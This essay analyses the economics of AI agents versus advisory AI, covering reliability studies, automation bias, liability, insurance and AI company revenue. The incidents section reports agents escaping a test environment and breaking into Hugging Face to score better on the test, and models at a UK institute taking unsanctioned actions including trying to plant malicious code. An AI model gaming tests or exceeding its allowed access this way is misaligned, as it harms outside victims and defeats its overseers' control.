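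Agents recover from faulty code more easily than from a faulty plan. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) tested this with "shadow evaluations" in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* They gave an agent the central question of an unpublished research paper, so it could not look up the findings. The paper's authors, who had spent months on the same question, then graded the agent's work as they would a conference submission. The researchers did this for two papers using Claude Opus 4.8, with six days and $3,000 of model use for each, plus computing for experiments.

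The agents completed all the engineering without help, but the authors graded the agents' papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. Each agent gave up its most ambitious aims within ten hours and never fundamentally changed its approach afterwards. The agents had other AI systems review their drafts, and these reviewers raised many of the objections the human graders later made. The agents responded by adding caveats to their existing findings. They finished early and left more than half of the money for model use unspent, so a larger budget would probably not have helped.

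Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that an AI had written the work and might have preferred their own way of answering the question. But a second system, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol running in Codex, failed in nearly all the same ways on one of the papers. Newer models have since overtaken both, so the study is better evidence of which abilities lag than of how far current agents can get.

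### Success on ordinary work

OpenAI's records of its own researchers' work show much lower success rates for coding agents than METR's horizons suggest. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents’ Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) reports that the rate on two-to-four-hour tasks rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October, and the rate on four-to-eight-hour tasks rose from 13 to 35 per cent.

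If an agent's chance of failing per minute stays the same throughout a task, doubling the task's length squares the success rate, so the October success rate for the longer tasks should have been about 21 per cent. The actual rate was higher, perhaps because researchers delegate a long task only when it suits an agent. OpenAI also warned that researchers may have changed what they delegate, so the rise since March doesn't measure improvement in the agents alone.

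An agent that succeeds less than half the time on three-hour tasks has a far shorter horizon than a working week. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) calculates that benchmark-based horizons at 80 per cent success are 33 times longer than those OpenAI observed internally and 41 times longer than Google's. Naam inferred the benchmark horizons from the models' general capability scores, so the exact ratios are uncertain, but that uncertainty is much too small to explain the whole gap.

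Some of the gap arises because METR chose self-contained tasks that a computer can mark, whereas most jobs depend on earlier conversations and familiarity with a project. METR found that agents did substantially worse when their work was judged as a whole instead of by automatic tests. Success also varies by type of work. Even within OpenAI, agents succeeded about three times as often at checking training runs as at some kinds of coding. A firm deciding what to delegate therefore needs success rates for its own kinds of work more than a general time horizon.

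The newest models are still weak at work that depends on judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI systems, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that Epoch AI tried six models on tasks from its own work, and none met the standard it expects of employees.

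Testing an agent only once on each task can also make it look more dependable than it is. Suppose an agent always succeeds at 80 of a firm's 100 sample tasks and succeeds at the other 20 three-quarters of the time. If the firm tries each task once, it will see about 95 successes, though it can rely on the agent for only 80 of the tasks.

### Why firms keep runs short

Firms can limit how far errors accumulate by having a person check the work at intervals. Suppose an agent with a half-life of 10 hours takes on a 10-hour job. If it works without interruption and starts again after every failure, it will need two attempts on average, or 20 hours. If a person checks each hour's work and sends back only what failed, each hour succeeds 93 per cent of the time and the job takes the agent about 10.7 hours on average. The firm saves more than nine hours of the agent's work, but a person has to make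 at least ten checks.

*Measuring Agents in Production* (2025) found that in 68 per cent of cases, working agents took at most ten steps before a person had to intervene. The researchers interviewed 20 teams and surveyed 306 practitioners, 86 of whom had agents in use. If each step succeeds 99 per cent of the time, all ten steps succeed about 90 per cent of the time. The developers named reliability as their greatest difficulty and dealt with it mainly through the design of the surrounding system rather than better algorithms.

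The survey predates the strongest current agents, and users have since become more ambitious. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026) analysed how people used Codex in the first half of 2026. The share of individual users who had asked it to do at least one task that would take a person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold. But these users may still check the work before using it, and they may accept a low success rate because they can discard the failures and lose little.

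### How well people check

Keeping runs short improves the results only if the person who checks each run at the end notices the errors. But people often defer to an automated system even when other information shows it is wrong, a tendency psychologists call automation bias.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Skitka, Mosier and Burdick had students monitor the same instruments in a simulated flight, some with and some without an automated aid that was usually right. When the aid failed to point out an event, the students who had it noticed the event 59 per cent of the time, compared with 97 per cent for those without it.

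Experience reduces automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on automated suggestions, but does not remove it. Dratsch and colleagues, in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), had 27 radiologists classify mammograms alongside suggestions that supposedly came from an AI. The least experienced chose the right category about 80 per cent of the time when the suggestion was right and 20 per cent when it was wrong. For the most experienced, accuracy fell from 82 to 46 per cent.

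These results weaken the case for tools as well as for supervised agents. Karnofsky's tool is safer than an agent because a person can reject its advice, but the radiologists could reject the advice and often did not. A firm that keeps a human in the loop may therefore get less protection than it expects.

Checking may also get worse as agents improve, because people find it hard to stay alert for rare events. Suppose an agent makes 20 serious errors in 1,000 jobs and a reviewer catches 12 of them, so eight get through. A better agent makes five, but the reviewer now expects the work to be right and catches one, so four get through. The agent's errors have fallen by three quarters, but the number that get through has fallen only by half. The reviewer now prevents one error per 1,000 jobs, so the firm has little reason to keep paying for the review.

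Firms can make checking more dependable by having reviewers reach their own answer before they see the agent's, or by adding known errors to the work to see how many the reviewers catch. Both methods take time, which reduces the saving from using an agent.

### Autonomy in stages

A firm or regulator can also start with full review and reduce it as evidence accumulates. Suppose a regulator lets an AI issue new acne prescriptions without a doctor's visit, but only from a short list of treatments applied to the skin. A physician approves every prescription for the first 100 patients. For the next 400, a physician reviews the decisions after the AI has made them. After that, a physician checks a weekly sample.

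This plan follows Karnofsky's rule that people should drop a check once experience has shown the step works. How much experience is enough depends on how rare and how serious the errors are. If an AI makes no errors in n independent cases, its true error rate is probably below about 3/n, at 95 per cent confidence. A clean record with 100 patients would rule out an error rate above about 3 per cent, and one with 500 would rule out a rate above about 0.6 per cent. If the physicians noticed only half of the errors, those limits would double.

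Such a record can justify autonomy for mild treatments, where a wrong choice usually means a rash or a wasted month. It would be poor evidence that an AI can safely prescribe more dangerous drugs, because an AI that made a fatal mistake once in every 1,000 prescriptions would still have a 61 per cent chance of treating 500 patients without making one.

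## Who bears the cost when agents are hard to control

Ordinary errors mostly hurt the firm that uses the agent, so the firm can count them in the cost of each task. But an agent can also do things nobody asked for that harm people who neither built nor bought it. Poor control makes an agent less profitable only to the extent that its buyer or developer pays for the damage.

Suppose a manufacturer's AI purchasing agent exceeds its instructions. If it orders the wrong parts, the manufacturer loses money, and so does the developer if the manufacturer then cancels its subscription. The two companies have a contract and can agree on a price that reflects the risk of wrong orders. But if the agent breaks into a supplier's network to find the lowest price the supplier would accept, the supplier has to pay for the repairs. The supplier never agreed to bear that risk, so its loss is an externality.

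### How a harmful agent can still be profitable

Let B be what an agent saves its owner in a year, H the expected damage to outsiders, and s the share of that damage the owner pays for. The owner gains from using the agent if B > sH, but the owner and the outsiders together gain only if B > H. If B lies between sH and H, a rational owner will use the agent even though it does more harm than good.

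Suppose an agent saves a firm £1 million a year and has a 1 per cent chance each year of doing £200 million of damage to outsiders, so H is £2 million. If victims notice half of the damage, trace a fifth of what they notice to the firm, and recover half of what they trace, then s is 0.5 × 0.2 × 0.5, or 5 per cent. The firm can expect to pay £100,000 a year and gain £900,000 overall, while the firm and outsiders together can expect to lose £1 million.

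The firm could instead limit what the agent can do, which would reduce the saving to £700,000 but also the chance of an accident to 0.05 per cent.

| | Unrestricted agent | Restricted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Annual saving | £1,000,000 | £700,000 |
| Expected damage to outsiders | £2,000,000 | £100,000 |
| Firm's gain if it pays for 5% of the damage | £900,000 | £695,000 |
| Firm's gain if it pays for all of it | −£1,000,000 | £600,000 |

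The firm prefers the restricted agent once it pays for more than about 16 per cent of the damage, so a law can change the firm's choice without requiring it to compensate victims in full.

However, a firm can't pay out more than it owns. If this one is worth £20 million, full liability for the unrestricted agent would cost it an average of only £200,000 a year, because it would go bankrupt before paying the rest. It would gain £800,000 from the unrestricted agent and £690,000 from the restricted one, so it would choose the dangerous one.

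Even the largest AI companies could be unable to pay for the damage their agents cause. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei (2026), warned that within 6 to 12 months a group of rogue agents might be able to do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. That is at least twice the $81 billion that Anthropic raised in November in the largest share offering on record (Ortutay, 2026, *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*).

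### The case that markets reward control

Buyers generally want a system that follows their instructions, so a developer whose purchasing agent orders the wrong parts will lose sales to a rival whose agent does as it is told. Cars are an encouraging but limited precedent. They became safer as they grew more powerful, but governments required many of the safety features, so car safety doesn't show how much safety buyers alone would have paid for. Drivers also have a personal interest in good brakes but less interest in protecting other people, and a heavy car can protect its occupants while making a collision deadlier for those in a lighter one.

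Developers have their own reasons to want control over their agents. The agents run on the developers' computers first, and developers compete for staff. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic for some responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few recruits do this, Amodei writes, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice, and customers sometimes have a similar effect. He calls this a "race to the top" and thinks it can counteract commercial pressure to cut corners.

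Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, likes this mechanism but points out in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026) that candidates may praise a practice because they think it will help them get hired, which would give other companies a false idea of how much it matters. The mechanism also rewards only what applicants can see from outside, such as a published safety policy, and they mostly can't see how good a company's internal monitoring is.

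### What followed the incidents of 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing its models' hacking skills with reduced safeguards when agents escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. The agents were looking for ways to score better on the test. Bengio attributes this kind of behaviour largely to training by trial and error.

The incident also disrupted OpenAI's own research. According to *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026), the agents compromised some of the company's research infrastructure. OpenAI quarantined the model mainly responsible, which it had built only for internal research, and delayed its most advanced reinforcement learning runs. It also restricted agents' internet access during research and spent more on monitoring. OpenAI reported no effect on customers' data or on how its products worked, so customers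 had little direct reason to leave, and it isn't clear whether the company lost any sales.

Hugging Face had more trouble recovering its costs. When it disclosed the attack on 16 July, it had already reported it to law enforcement but did not know who was behind it (The Record, *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*). OpenAI made the connection on 20 July and announced it the next day, so Hugging Face learned who was responsible from the company that might have to pay. Hugging Face then asked for $100 million worth of computing and full records of what the agents had done. OpenAI had agreed to neither by 27 July (Constantin, *Hugging Face wants $100mn of compute from OpenAI*, 2026). Hugging Face's chief executive, Clement Delangue, chose not to sue (TechSpot, *Hugging Face's CEO isn't suing OpenAI over the AI hack*, 2026).

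A non-profit, Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology, sued OpenAI in September over the attack on Hugging Face. The group was not the target, but it argues that it can bring the case because responding to the attack used its own money and staff time. Its complaint accuses OpenAI of insisting on "externalizing the harms of its unsafe decision-making" (Lotz, 2026, *OpenAI hit with landmark lawsuit following Hugging Face hack*). The group wants a court order against further unauthorised access and does not ask for damages. *OpenAI lawsuit asks court to stop its AI agents hacking again* (Constantin, 2026) reports that this appears to be the first public case that seeks to hold a developer liable for harm done by its rogue systems. OpenAI calls the case completely without merit. Even if the group wins, Hugging Face will not get its money back, but a court order could make a repeat much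 more expensive for OpenAI.

The other incident happened at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models. AISI's *Incident Report* says that on 28 July its staff noticed unusual data transfers during a test with open internet access and some safety filters disabled. They found 19 unsanctioned actions by Anthropic's Mythos 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Pinsent Masons' *UK security body confirms ‘unprompted’ cyber attacks by AI agents*. In the most serious case, an agent tried to insert malicious code into a public software project. AISI knew of no real-world harm, so there was no obvious victim to claim compensation. If someone had been harmed, a court would have had to divide responsibility between the developers who trained the models and AISI, which ran them with some filters disabled.

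Less than four months later, investors bought Anthropic's shares in the record offering. They evidently didn't expect such incidents to ruin the company, although they might have paid more if the incidents hadn't happened.

Both incidents became public and investigators identified the models, so conditions were unusually favourable for making developers pay. Even so, developers' known costs came mainly from their own repairs and delays. Lotz mentions reports of tens of thousands of other possible cases of agents misbehaving. Outsiders can assess most such cases only if the developers publish the details.

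### Insurance

Insurance can replace a rare, large loss with a regular premium. An insurer that covered all the damage in the example above would have to charge at least £2 million a year for the unrestricted agent and £100,000 for the restricted one. If the law made this cover compulsory, even the firm worth £20 million would choose the restricted agent.

In August, insurers appeared to be preparing to exclude AI risks from their policies (Jergler (2026), *Insurer Interest in AI Coverage Exclusions Growing as Risk Becomes Omnipresent*). By November, the exclusions were spreading through general liability policies, which cover injury and damage to others, and professional liability policies, which cover mistakes in a firm's services (Lucas (2026), *Why your clients probably aren’t covered for AI*). Lyons (2026), in *Arising Out of AI?*, expects disputes over what the exclusions cover.

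Cyber insurers are asking whether an autonomous system fits a policy's definition of an attacker, and who is liable when its actions cause a loss, according to Reuters' *As AI agents go rogue, cyber insurers are adapting their policies* (2026). A policy written to cover attacks by criminals may not cover damage by an agent whose developer lost control of it.

An exclusion gives a large firm more reason to control its agents, because the firm must now pay for accidents itself. It has much less effect on a firm that would go bankrupt anyway, and that firm's victims lose the insurer that might have paid them. It also can't influence firms that don't know about it, and Lucas thinks most policyholders haven't checked. Erin Kenneally, whose company aims to supply insurers with evidence for pricing AI risks, makes a similar claim in *AI Exclusions Are Spreading* (Hinton, 2026), and adds that standard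 security measures did not help in 92 per cent of AI incidents. Kenneally has a product to sell, but if the figure is even roughly right, insurers can't price AI risks by checking whether a firm has good passwords and up-to-date software.

### Costs that developers chose to bear

Anthropic has delayed some of its own work without a customer or court requiring it. In November 2026, Amodei announced that the company had postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. It also paused the general release of new frontier models until its filters against misuse improve. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model to improve the abilities of later ones.

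*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes a passage in which Amodei considers six weeks a very substantial delay, because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic leads by three months, the delay uses up half its lead.

The delay may change much less for the rest of the world. The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, modelled these measures in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026). It estimated that the pretraining delay postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because Anthropic's other research continues. The group thinks this estimate is slightly too low. A waiting period before using new models for research has more effect because it slows every round of improvement.

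| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all office work |
|---|---|---|
| 14-day wait, applied throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |
| 60-to-90-day wait, as Amodei proposes for legislation | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |

These medians have wide uncertainty ranges, and they measure only how long capabilities are delayed. Anthropic wanted the six weeks to improve security and training, which could make the next model safer even if it arrived only a few days later.

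Competition explains why a developer rarely chooses a longer delay on its own. Suppose two developers share a market worth 100. If they move at the same speed, each earns 50. If only one delays, it earns 20 and its rival earns 80. Each delay also makes a serious accident less likely, which is worth 10 to each developer.

If neither company delays, each gets 50. If only one delays, it gets 20 + 10 = 30 and its rival gets 90. If both delay, each gets 50 + 20 = 70. Each company does better by not delaying, whatever the other does, so each ends up with 50 although both would prefer 70. Neither company counts the benefit to outsiders from fewer accidents.

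A rule that binds both companies lets them reach 70. This is why Amodei wants governments to help, and he notes that some useful agreements between competitors would face legal obstacles without government support. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom but objects to letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that Anthropic was winning the race when Amodei first proposed slowing down. That is a good reason to doubt that weaker competitors would volunteer to slow down, or that Anthropic would still do so if it fell behind.

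This competition rewards developing any powerful AI quickly. It favours autonomy and training on outcomes where they improve products or speed up research. It leaves companies less time to check whether training has produced lasting goals, though it gives them no reason to want such goals. The damage from a hidden goal might also fall mostly on outsiders, so a company would gain only part of the benefit of finding the goal.

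### Liability and approval

Amodei proposes that AI companies should pay for harm they cause when they fail to take reasonable care, with responsibility divided according to fault. In the passage Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei adds that obeying safety regulations should not protect a company from such claims, and that regulation and liability are both necessary. Mowshowitz agrees that liability alone is not enough, because "the incentives do not line up".

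Under liability for fault, if a court decides that the firm in the example above took reasonable care with its unrestricted agent, the firm pays nothing for an accident. It will then keep using an agent that does £2 million of expected damage to save £1 million. Under strict liability, which requires payment whether or not anyone was careless, a firm with enough money to pay for the damage would stop. But strict liability can also discourage useful agents whose benefits go mostly to people other than the owner.

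Approval rules apply before damage occurs, so they don't depend on victims finding the culprit or on the culprit being able to pay. Amodei wants governments to be able to block releases and internal training that pose an unacceptable risk. Lifland supports this power but expects its use to be disputed, because nobody can yet measure the risks well. An approval rule therefore works only as well as the tests behind it. Officials who fear blame for accidents may also block agents whose benefits exceed their risks.

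European law already has a form of strict liability. The revised Product Liability Directive of 2024 counts software, including AI, as a product and covers products that go on sale after 9 December 2026. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the maker was careless. Only individuals can claim under it, so a company in Hugging Face's position could not. The European Commission withdrew a separate proposal on AI liability in 2025.

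### Whether any rule treats agents differently

The EU's AI Act of 2024 puts agents and predictive models in one category, defined as systems with "varying levels of autonomy" that produce predictions, recommendations or decisions. The strictest duties depend mainly on what a system is for, such as choosing job applicants or assessing credit. The makers of a system with such a use must design it so that people can oversee and stop it, whether it ranks applicants or rejects them itself. This reduces the advantage of agents in those fields, because their owners still have to pay for some supervision. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing these duties, which were due to begin in August 2026.

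An older European law, the General Data Protection Regulation, does treat decisions differently depending on whether a human takes a real part in them, and restricts those that seriously affect a person without such involvement. But in 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself count as such a decision if a lender relies heavily on the score. A firm therefore can't avoid the rule by adding an employee who approves whatever the model recommends.

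California's AB 316 prevents a defendant from arguing that an AI caused the harm on its own, a defence that would have become more useful as systems became more autonomous. A victim must still prove the rest of the case, so agents' developers aren't automatically liable.

Insurers could charge less to cover predictive models that only advise than to cover agents. But if a policy excluded any loss "arising out of" AI, a firm would bear the loss itself whether an employee followed a bad forecast or an agent attacked someone else's network.

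A liability rule that covers both predictive models and agents may still cost agent developers more. A person usually decides whether to act on a predictive model's forecast, and if the forecast is bad, a court may put much of the blame on that person. An agent's developer has no such person to share the blame for each action. Stricter liability would therefore give developers a reason to sell systems that advise rather than act, or to require customers to approve the most dangerous steps. Requiring approval might protect developers more than the public, because customers who have approved many harmless actions may stop reading the requests.

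## What buyers and laboratories have chosen so far

Spending is good evidence of what people want, because money spent on one thing isn't available for another. Economists call a preference inferred this way a revealed preference. But AI spending needs careful interpretation, because a firm's bill depends largely on how much text a system processes, and many widely used predictive systems are free or included in another product. Spending also can't show whether buyers would have preferred something nobody sells, such as LawZero's Scientist AI.

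### What Anthropic's customers pay for

Some of the most detailed figures come from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which companies file with US regulators before selling shares to the public. *Anthropic files to go public on NASDAQ as $ANT* (Franzen, 2026) reports that Anthropic's revenue was $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, 14 times as much as a year earlier. Revenue in the next three months was $17 billion, according to *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (Nolan, 2026). About 80 per cent of the first-half revenue came from customers who pay by usage, and the rest came from subscriptions.

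The filing gives much of the credit to Claude Code, the company's coding agent. *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says* (Rijo, 2026) quotes the filing as saying that Claude Code changed the market's idea of what an AI system could do, because it plans, tests and debugs as well as suggesting the next line. Business users who do not use Claude Code spent less than $75 a month on average in the third quarter. The top 5 per cent of those who use it spent about 20 times as much, or up to $1,500 a month, according to *看了招股书，我终于知道为什么Anthropic不在乎用户了* on the Chinese financial news site 华尔街见闻.

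This comparison is between the heaviest Claude Code users and the average of the $75 group. If the other 95 per cent of Claude Code users spent $100 a month, the average for all of them would be about $170, a little over twice the $75. If they spent $400, the average would be about $455, or six times as much. The 20-fold figure therefore shows how much the heaviest users of an agent will spend, but is a poor guide to what typical users spend. The $75 group may also include people who use an agent as well as chat, because it may include users of Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work.

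A tool with a small bill can also bring a large benefit. At $120 an hour, the rate Ord used for a software engineer, $75 pays for less than 40 minutes of work, so an assistant that costs $75 a month is worth buying if it saves its user an hour. The heaviest users of Claude Code have to save about 12 and a half hours a month to cover their bills. Spending is therefore a rough minimum for the benefit that buyers expect, and only when somebody is monitoring the bill. Axios' *Anthropic faces AI spending backlash before IPO* (2026) quotes a consultant whose client accidentally spent half a billion dollars on Claude in a month.

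Accidents like that cannot explain the general growth. 华尔街见闻 puts the company's net revenue retention, which excludes individual subscribers, at about 900 per cent. This means that existing customers were spending about nine times as much as a year earlier. Some of these firms may still be experimenting, but many have seen several months of results and chosen to buy more.

### Delegation and assistance

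Anthropic's researchers classify AI use as automation when people hand over a task and as augmentation when they want help with it. They classed 52 per cent of November 2025 conversations on Claude.ai, the company's chat service, as augmentation and 45 per cent as automation. Anthropic (2026) found that augmentation's share had risen slightly by February, both on Claude.ai and among the requests that customers' own software sends to the model.

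Part of the rise in augmentation on Claude.ai could have come from people taking delegated work elsewhere. The Decoder notes that coding was moving from the chat service to direct connections with the model, where Claude Code made up a growing share. But this can't explain why augmentation also rose on those direct connections.

In June 2026, Anthropic (2026) compared how people made the same things with different products. The median conversation that produced a blog post took 13 rounds of discussion in chat or Cowork, while the median Claude Code session that produced one contained a single instruction from a person. Anthropic also rated how many decisions people left to the model, on a scale from one to five. Claude Code scored 0.37 points higher on average, and about two thirds of the difference came from people delegating more decisions within the same kinds of work.

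The gap shrank to 0.26 points among sessions that used Sonnet, one of Anthropic's mid-range models, so a more capable model does not explain most of it. This fits the view that autonomy depends heavily on the software around a model. But people who want to hand over a whole task may choose Claude Code for that reason. The study can't show how much Claude Code changes people's habits and how much it attracts people who already have them.

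People sometimes stay involved in the tasks they delegate. Conversations about work typical of the best-paid third of occupations used about twice as many tokens as those about work typical of the worst-paid third, but people also took 1.53 times as many turns in them. DoNews' *Anthropic报告：Claude Code用户编程智能体使用率翻倍* (2026), an automatically generated news summary, describes another Anthropic study, of about 400,000 Claude Code sessions. If the summary is accurate, users delegated about 80 per cent of the execution to Claude but made 70 per cent of the planning decisions themselves.

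Employers report a similar pattern. Anthropic's *Working with AI* (2026) interviewed people at 58 companies that use Claude. They described few layoffs but less hiring, and said the most valuable uses often involved reorganising jobs around AI. This differs from buying a system to replace a worker outright. The sample contained only customers, so it leaves out firms that tried agents and gave them up.

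### Easy checking, heavy use and low prices

Agents may sell well for reasons other than a general preference for them. For example, programming suits them unusually well because software can check much of the work, and coding was the most common use of Claude.ai in February, at 35 per cent.

Cowork is a test of whether the demand extends beyond programming. Anthropic released an early version in January 2026, and according to the filing, which Rijo quotes, people adopted it faster than they had adopted Claude Code at the same stage. But Anthropic had far more customers by then, so a new product could spread faster without being more attractive. Users without Claude Code still spent less than $75 a month in the third quarter, including any spending on Cowork. Office workers seem willing to try agents, but they don't yet spend nearly as much on them as programmers do.

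Agents also use more computing than chatbots, which raises revenue when customers pay by usage. In the June study, conversations about building apps used more than three times as many tokens as the median conversation, and a typical explanation used about a fifth as many as the median. Building an app therefore takes at least 15 times as many tokens as an explanation, and brings in at least 15 times as much revenue at the same price per token.

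Token use is a poor measure of an answer's value. Pharmacists earn nearly three times as much as statistical assistants, yet conversations about pharmacists' work used about one twentieth as many tokens. A pharmacist who checks whether two drugs interact may need only a sentence. Comparing revenue therefore exaggerates the demand for agents relative to advice, though buyers of agents did choose to pay more.

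Subsidies are a weaker explanation, at least for Anthropic's sales as a whole. The company's operating loss for the first half of 2026 was $693 million, about 4 per cent of its revenue. Prices about 4 per cent higher would have covered its operating costs if customers had bought the same amount. Nolan reports an operating loss of $567 million in the third quarter, but that was after $2 billion in charges for matching employees' charitable donations. Price cuts and discounts reduced third-quarter revenue by about $600 million, about 3.5 per cent of the total.

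Some products could still be priced well below cost. A subscriber who pays a fixed monthly fee can run an agent long enough to cost Anthropic more than the fee. Some customers are start-ups spending their investors' money, a subsidy that Anthropic's accounts would not show. But Anthropic also subsidises free access to Claude, which it books as marketing. Free users probably chat more than they run agents, so this subsidy makes advice look more popular than it would be at full price.

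### Where prediction sells

Predictive models have succeeded in several fields without becoming agents. The European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts began running an AI forecasting model alongside its physics-based one in February 2025. The centre said the new model was up to 20 per cent better on some measures and used about a thousandth of the energy per forecast. Airlines and farmers still decide how to act on the forecasts, and an agent that could reroute aircraft would need the same forecasts to do so.

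Biologists made a similar choice with AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting a protein's three-dimensional shape from its amino acid sequence. DeepMind and its partners published more than 200 million predicted structures, and two of the system's developers shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry. A laboratory can look up a structure in seconds, instead of spending months measuring it, and then decide which experiment to run. The database is free, so this large benefit adds almost nothing to AI companies' recorded revenue.

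Fraud scoring earns money mostly as part of other services. Card networks estimate the chance that each payment is fraudulent, and Visa said it prevented $40 billion of fraud in the year to September 2023. Banks wanted immediate action and got it without a system that plans, by attaching a simple rule to a forecast. The whole arrangement is highly autonomous even though the model only predicts.

Companies also sell advice through chatbots on a very large scale. In Anthropic's June study, explanations were the most common output of chat and Cowork, at 17 per cent of conversations, and guidance made up another 11 per cent. Nearly half of personal conversations ended in an explanation or a recommendation. This is good evidence of demand for tool AI, but not for pure predictive models, because developers train chatbots partly on what people like.

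User counts also favour chat. MediaPost's *Anthropic Files Draft IPO Registration* cites a forecast that 36.6 per cent of US internet users will use ChatGPT in 2026, 27.4 per cent Google's Gemini and 5.4 per cent Claude. Chat can bring in large sums too. DoNews gives OpenAI's 2025 revenue as $13.1 billion, nearly three times Anthropic's $4.6 billion, and much of OpenAI's came from ChatGPT subscriptions. Anthropic has since grown very fast by selling to businesses, so new spending may go to agents even while more people use AI for answers.

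This comparison will get harder to make because customers no longer have to choose between buying a tool and buying an agent. In September 2026, Anthropic began to merge Cowork with its chat service, so that a user can ask a question and then hand over a long task in the same conversation. OpenAI's subscriptions also include Codex. A subscription is therefore weaker evidence of which one the customer wanted.

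### From predicting clicks to changing habits

YouTube moved away from pure prediction while still appearing to offer a list of suggestions. Its early recommendations favoured videos that people were likely to click on. This rewarded misleading titles, because a click counted even if the viewer left after ten seconds. In 2012 the company began to favour videos that people would spend longer watching. YouTube later said that views immediately fell by 20 per cent, but it kept the change.

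When YouTube later switched to reinforcement learning, the example Branwen cites, it also took account of what viewers did afterwards. The three invented videos below show why each change leads to a different recommendation. The last two columns give the chance of a click multiplied by the minutes watched.

| Video | Chance of a click | Minutes watched at once | Extra minutes on later days | Expected minutes at once | Expected minutes in all |
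|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10% | 1 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| B | 6% | 8 | 0 | 0.48 | 0.48 |
| C | 5% | 8 | 5 | 0.40 | 0.65 |

In an example with three videos, a system that ranks them by predicted clicks recommends A, one that ranks them by immediate watching time recommends B, and one trained on total watching time recommends C, because C brings viewers back. The third system earns its reward partly by changing what viewers do later, so it is goal-directed in a way that a click predictor is not.

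Minmin Chen and colleagues at Google described in 2018 how the system learned from records of earlier recommendations, so it did not have to try everything on live viewers. Older versions of the system had made those recommendations, so the researchers gave more weight to choices that the new version would make more often than they did. If an old version showed a video 1 per cent of the time and the new one would show it 4 per cent of the time, each recorded result for that video counts four times. The researchers limited very large weights because a few unusual viewers could otherwise dominate the training.

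YouTube's software already chose recommendations without human approval, so its autonomy did not change much. The company changed how the software was trained, and it had a commercial reason to do so because it sells advertising and benefits when people return.

A recommender of this kind also comes closer than most products to having a lasting goal, since it favours future watching in every session, whatever the viewer came to find. This incentive arises because advertisers pay for the service while viewers use it. A firm that buys a coding agent for its own staff has no such reason to want an agent that pursues somebody else's aim. YouTube can replace its recommender's objective at any time, and training does not reward the system for preventing that.

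### Agents that use predictors

Protein design is another move from prediction towards action. AlphaFold estimates the shape of a given protein, whereas a designer wants a new protein that does a particular job, such as attaching to a virus. The designer proposes a sequence, estimates how it will fold, rejects weak candidates and tries again. An agent can run this search, but it needs good predictions in each round.

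In November 2026 OpenAI reported that its general-purpose GPT-6 models could design proteins by reasoning and writing code, work that biologists usually give to specialised models. In laboratory tests, proteins based on GPT-6.2's designs showed evidence of attaching to all five targets. Specialised models helped supply the sequences and choose the candidates, so the experiment does not show that a general agent can replace them.

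About 11 per cent of the designs attached to their targets. If each design had an independent 11 per cent chance, a laboratory that tested 20 would have a 90 per cent chance of finding at least one that attached. Targets differ in difficulty, and attaching to one is only an early step towards a medicine. But when laboratory tests are cheap, a buyer can use an agent even if most of its designs fail. Testing also keeps people in control of what gets made from the results.

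Agents and predictors are complements in this work. A better predictor of protein shapes lets the agent reject bad designs sooner, and an agent that proposes thousands of designs requires more predictions. Spending on agents can therefore increase the use of predictive models, even if the company that sells the agent collects most of the money.

### Why laboratories want agents for themselves

Unlike their customers, AI companies can use agents to help build their next model, which gives them another reason to improve agents. Anthropic estimated that Claude led 26 per cent of the company's AI research and development work in August 2026, up from less than 1 per cent in February. The estimate relies on ratings by the company's own models, and people still supervised the work. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028.

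METR, which had access to Anthropic's internal data, estimated in November 2026 that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. It thought most of the acceleration probably came from AI's help with research. The estimate covers well-specified tasks, which suit agents best, so progress on work that depends on judgement may have sped up less.

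Amdahl's formula gives a rough check on these figures. If AI took over 26 per cent of research and did it instantly, while people did the rest at their old speed, research overall would go about 1.35 times as fast, well short of double. But AI also speeds up work that people lead, and faster research does not translate into better models at a fixed rate.

Suppose two developers each need 12 months to produce a new model, and one of them builds an agent that makes its research a third faster, cutting that time to nine months. After three models it is nine months ahead of its rival, even if it has never sold the agent. It can also use the agent before releasing it, and pays only for the computing instead of the list price. The developer therefore has reason to spend more on agents than sales alone would justify.

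Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the filing to mean that the core of Anthropic's business plan is "closing the loop", in which AI improves AI, and that the company will lose to its rivals if it fails to do this. A company selling shares has an incentive to describe an ambitious plan, but the competitive pressure depends only on whether rivals think the plan might work.

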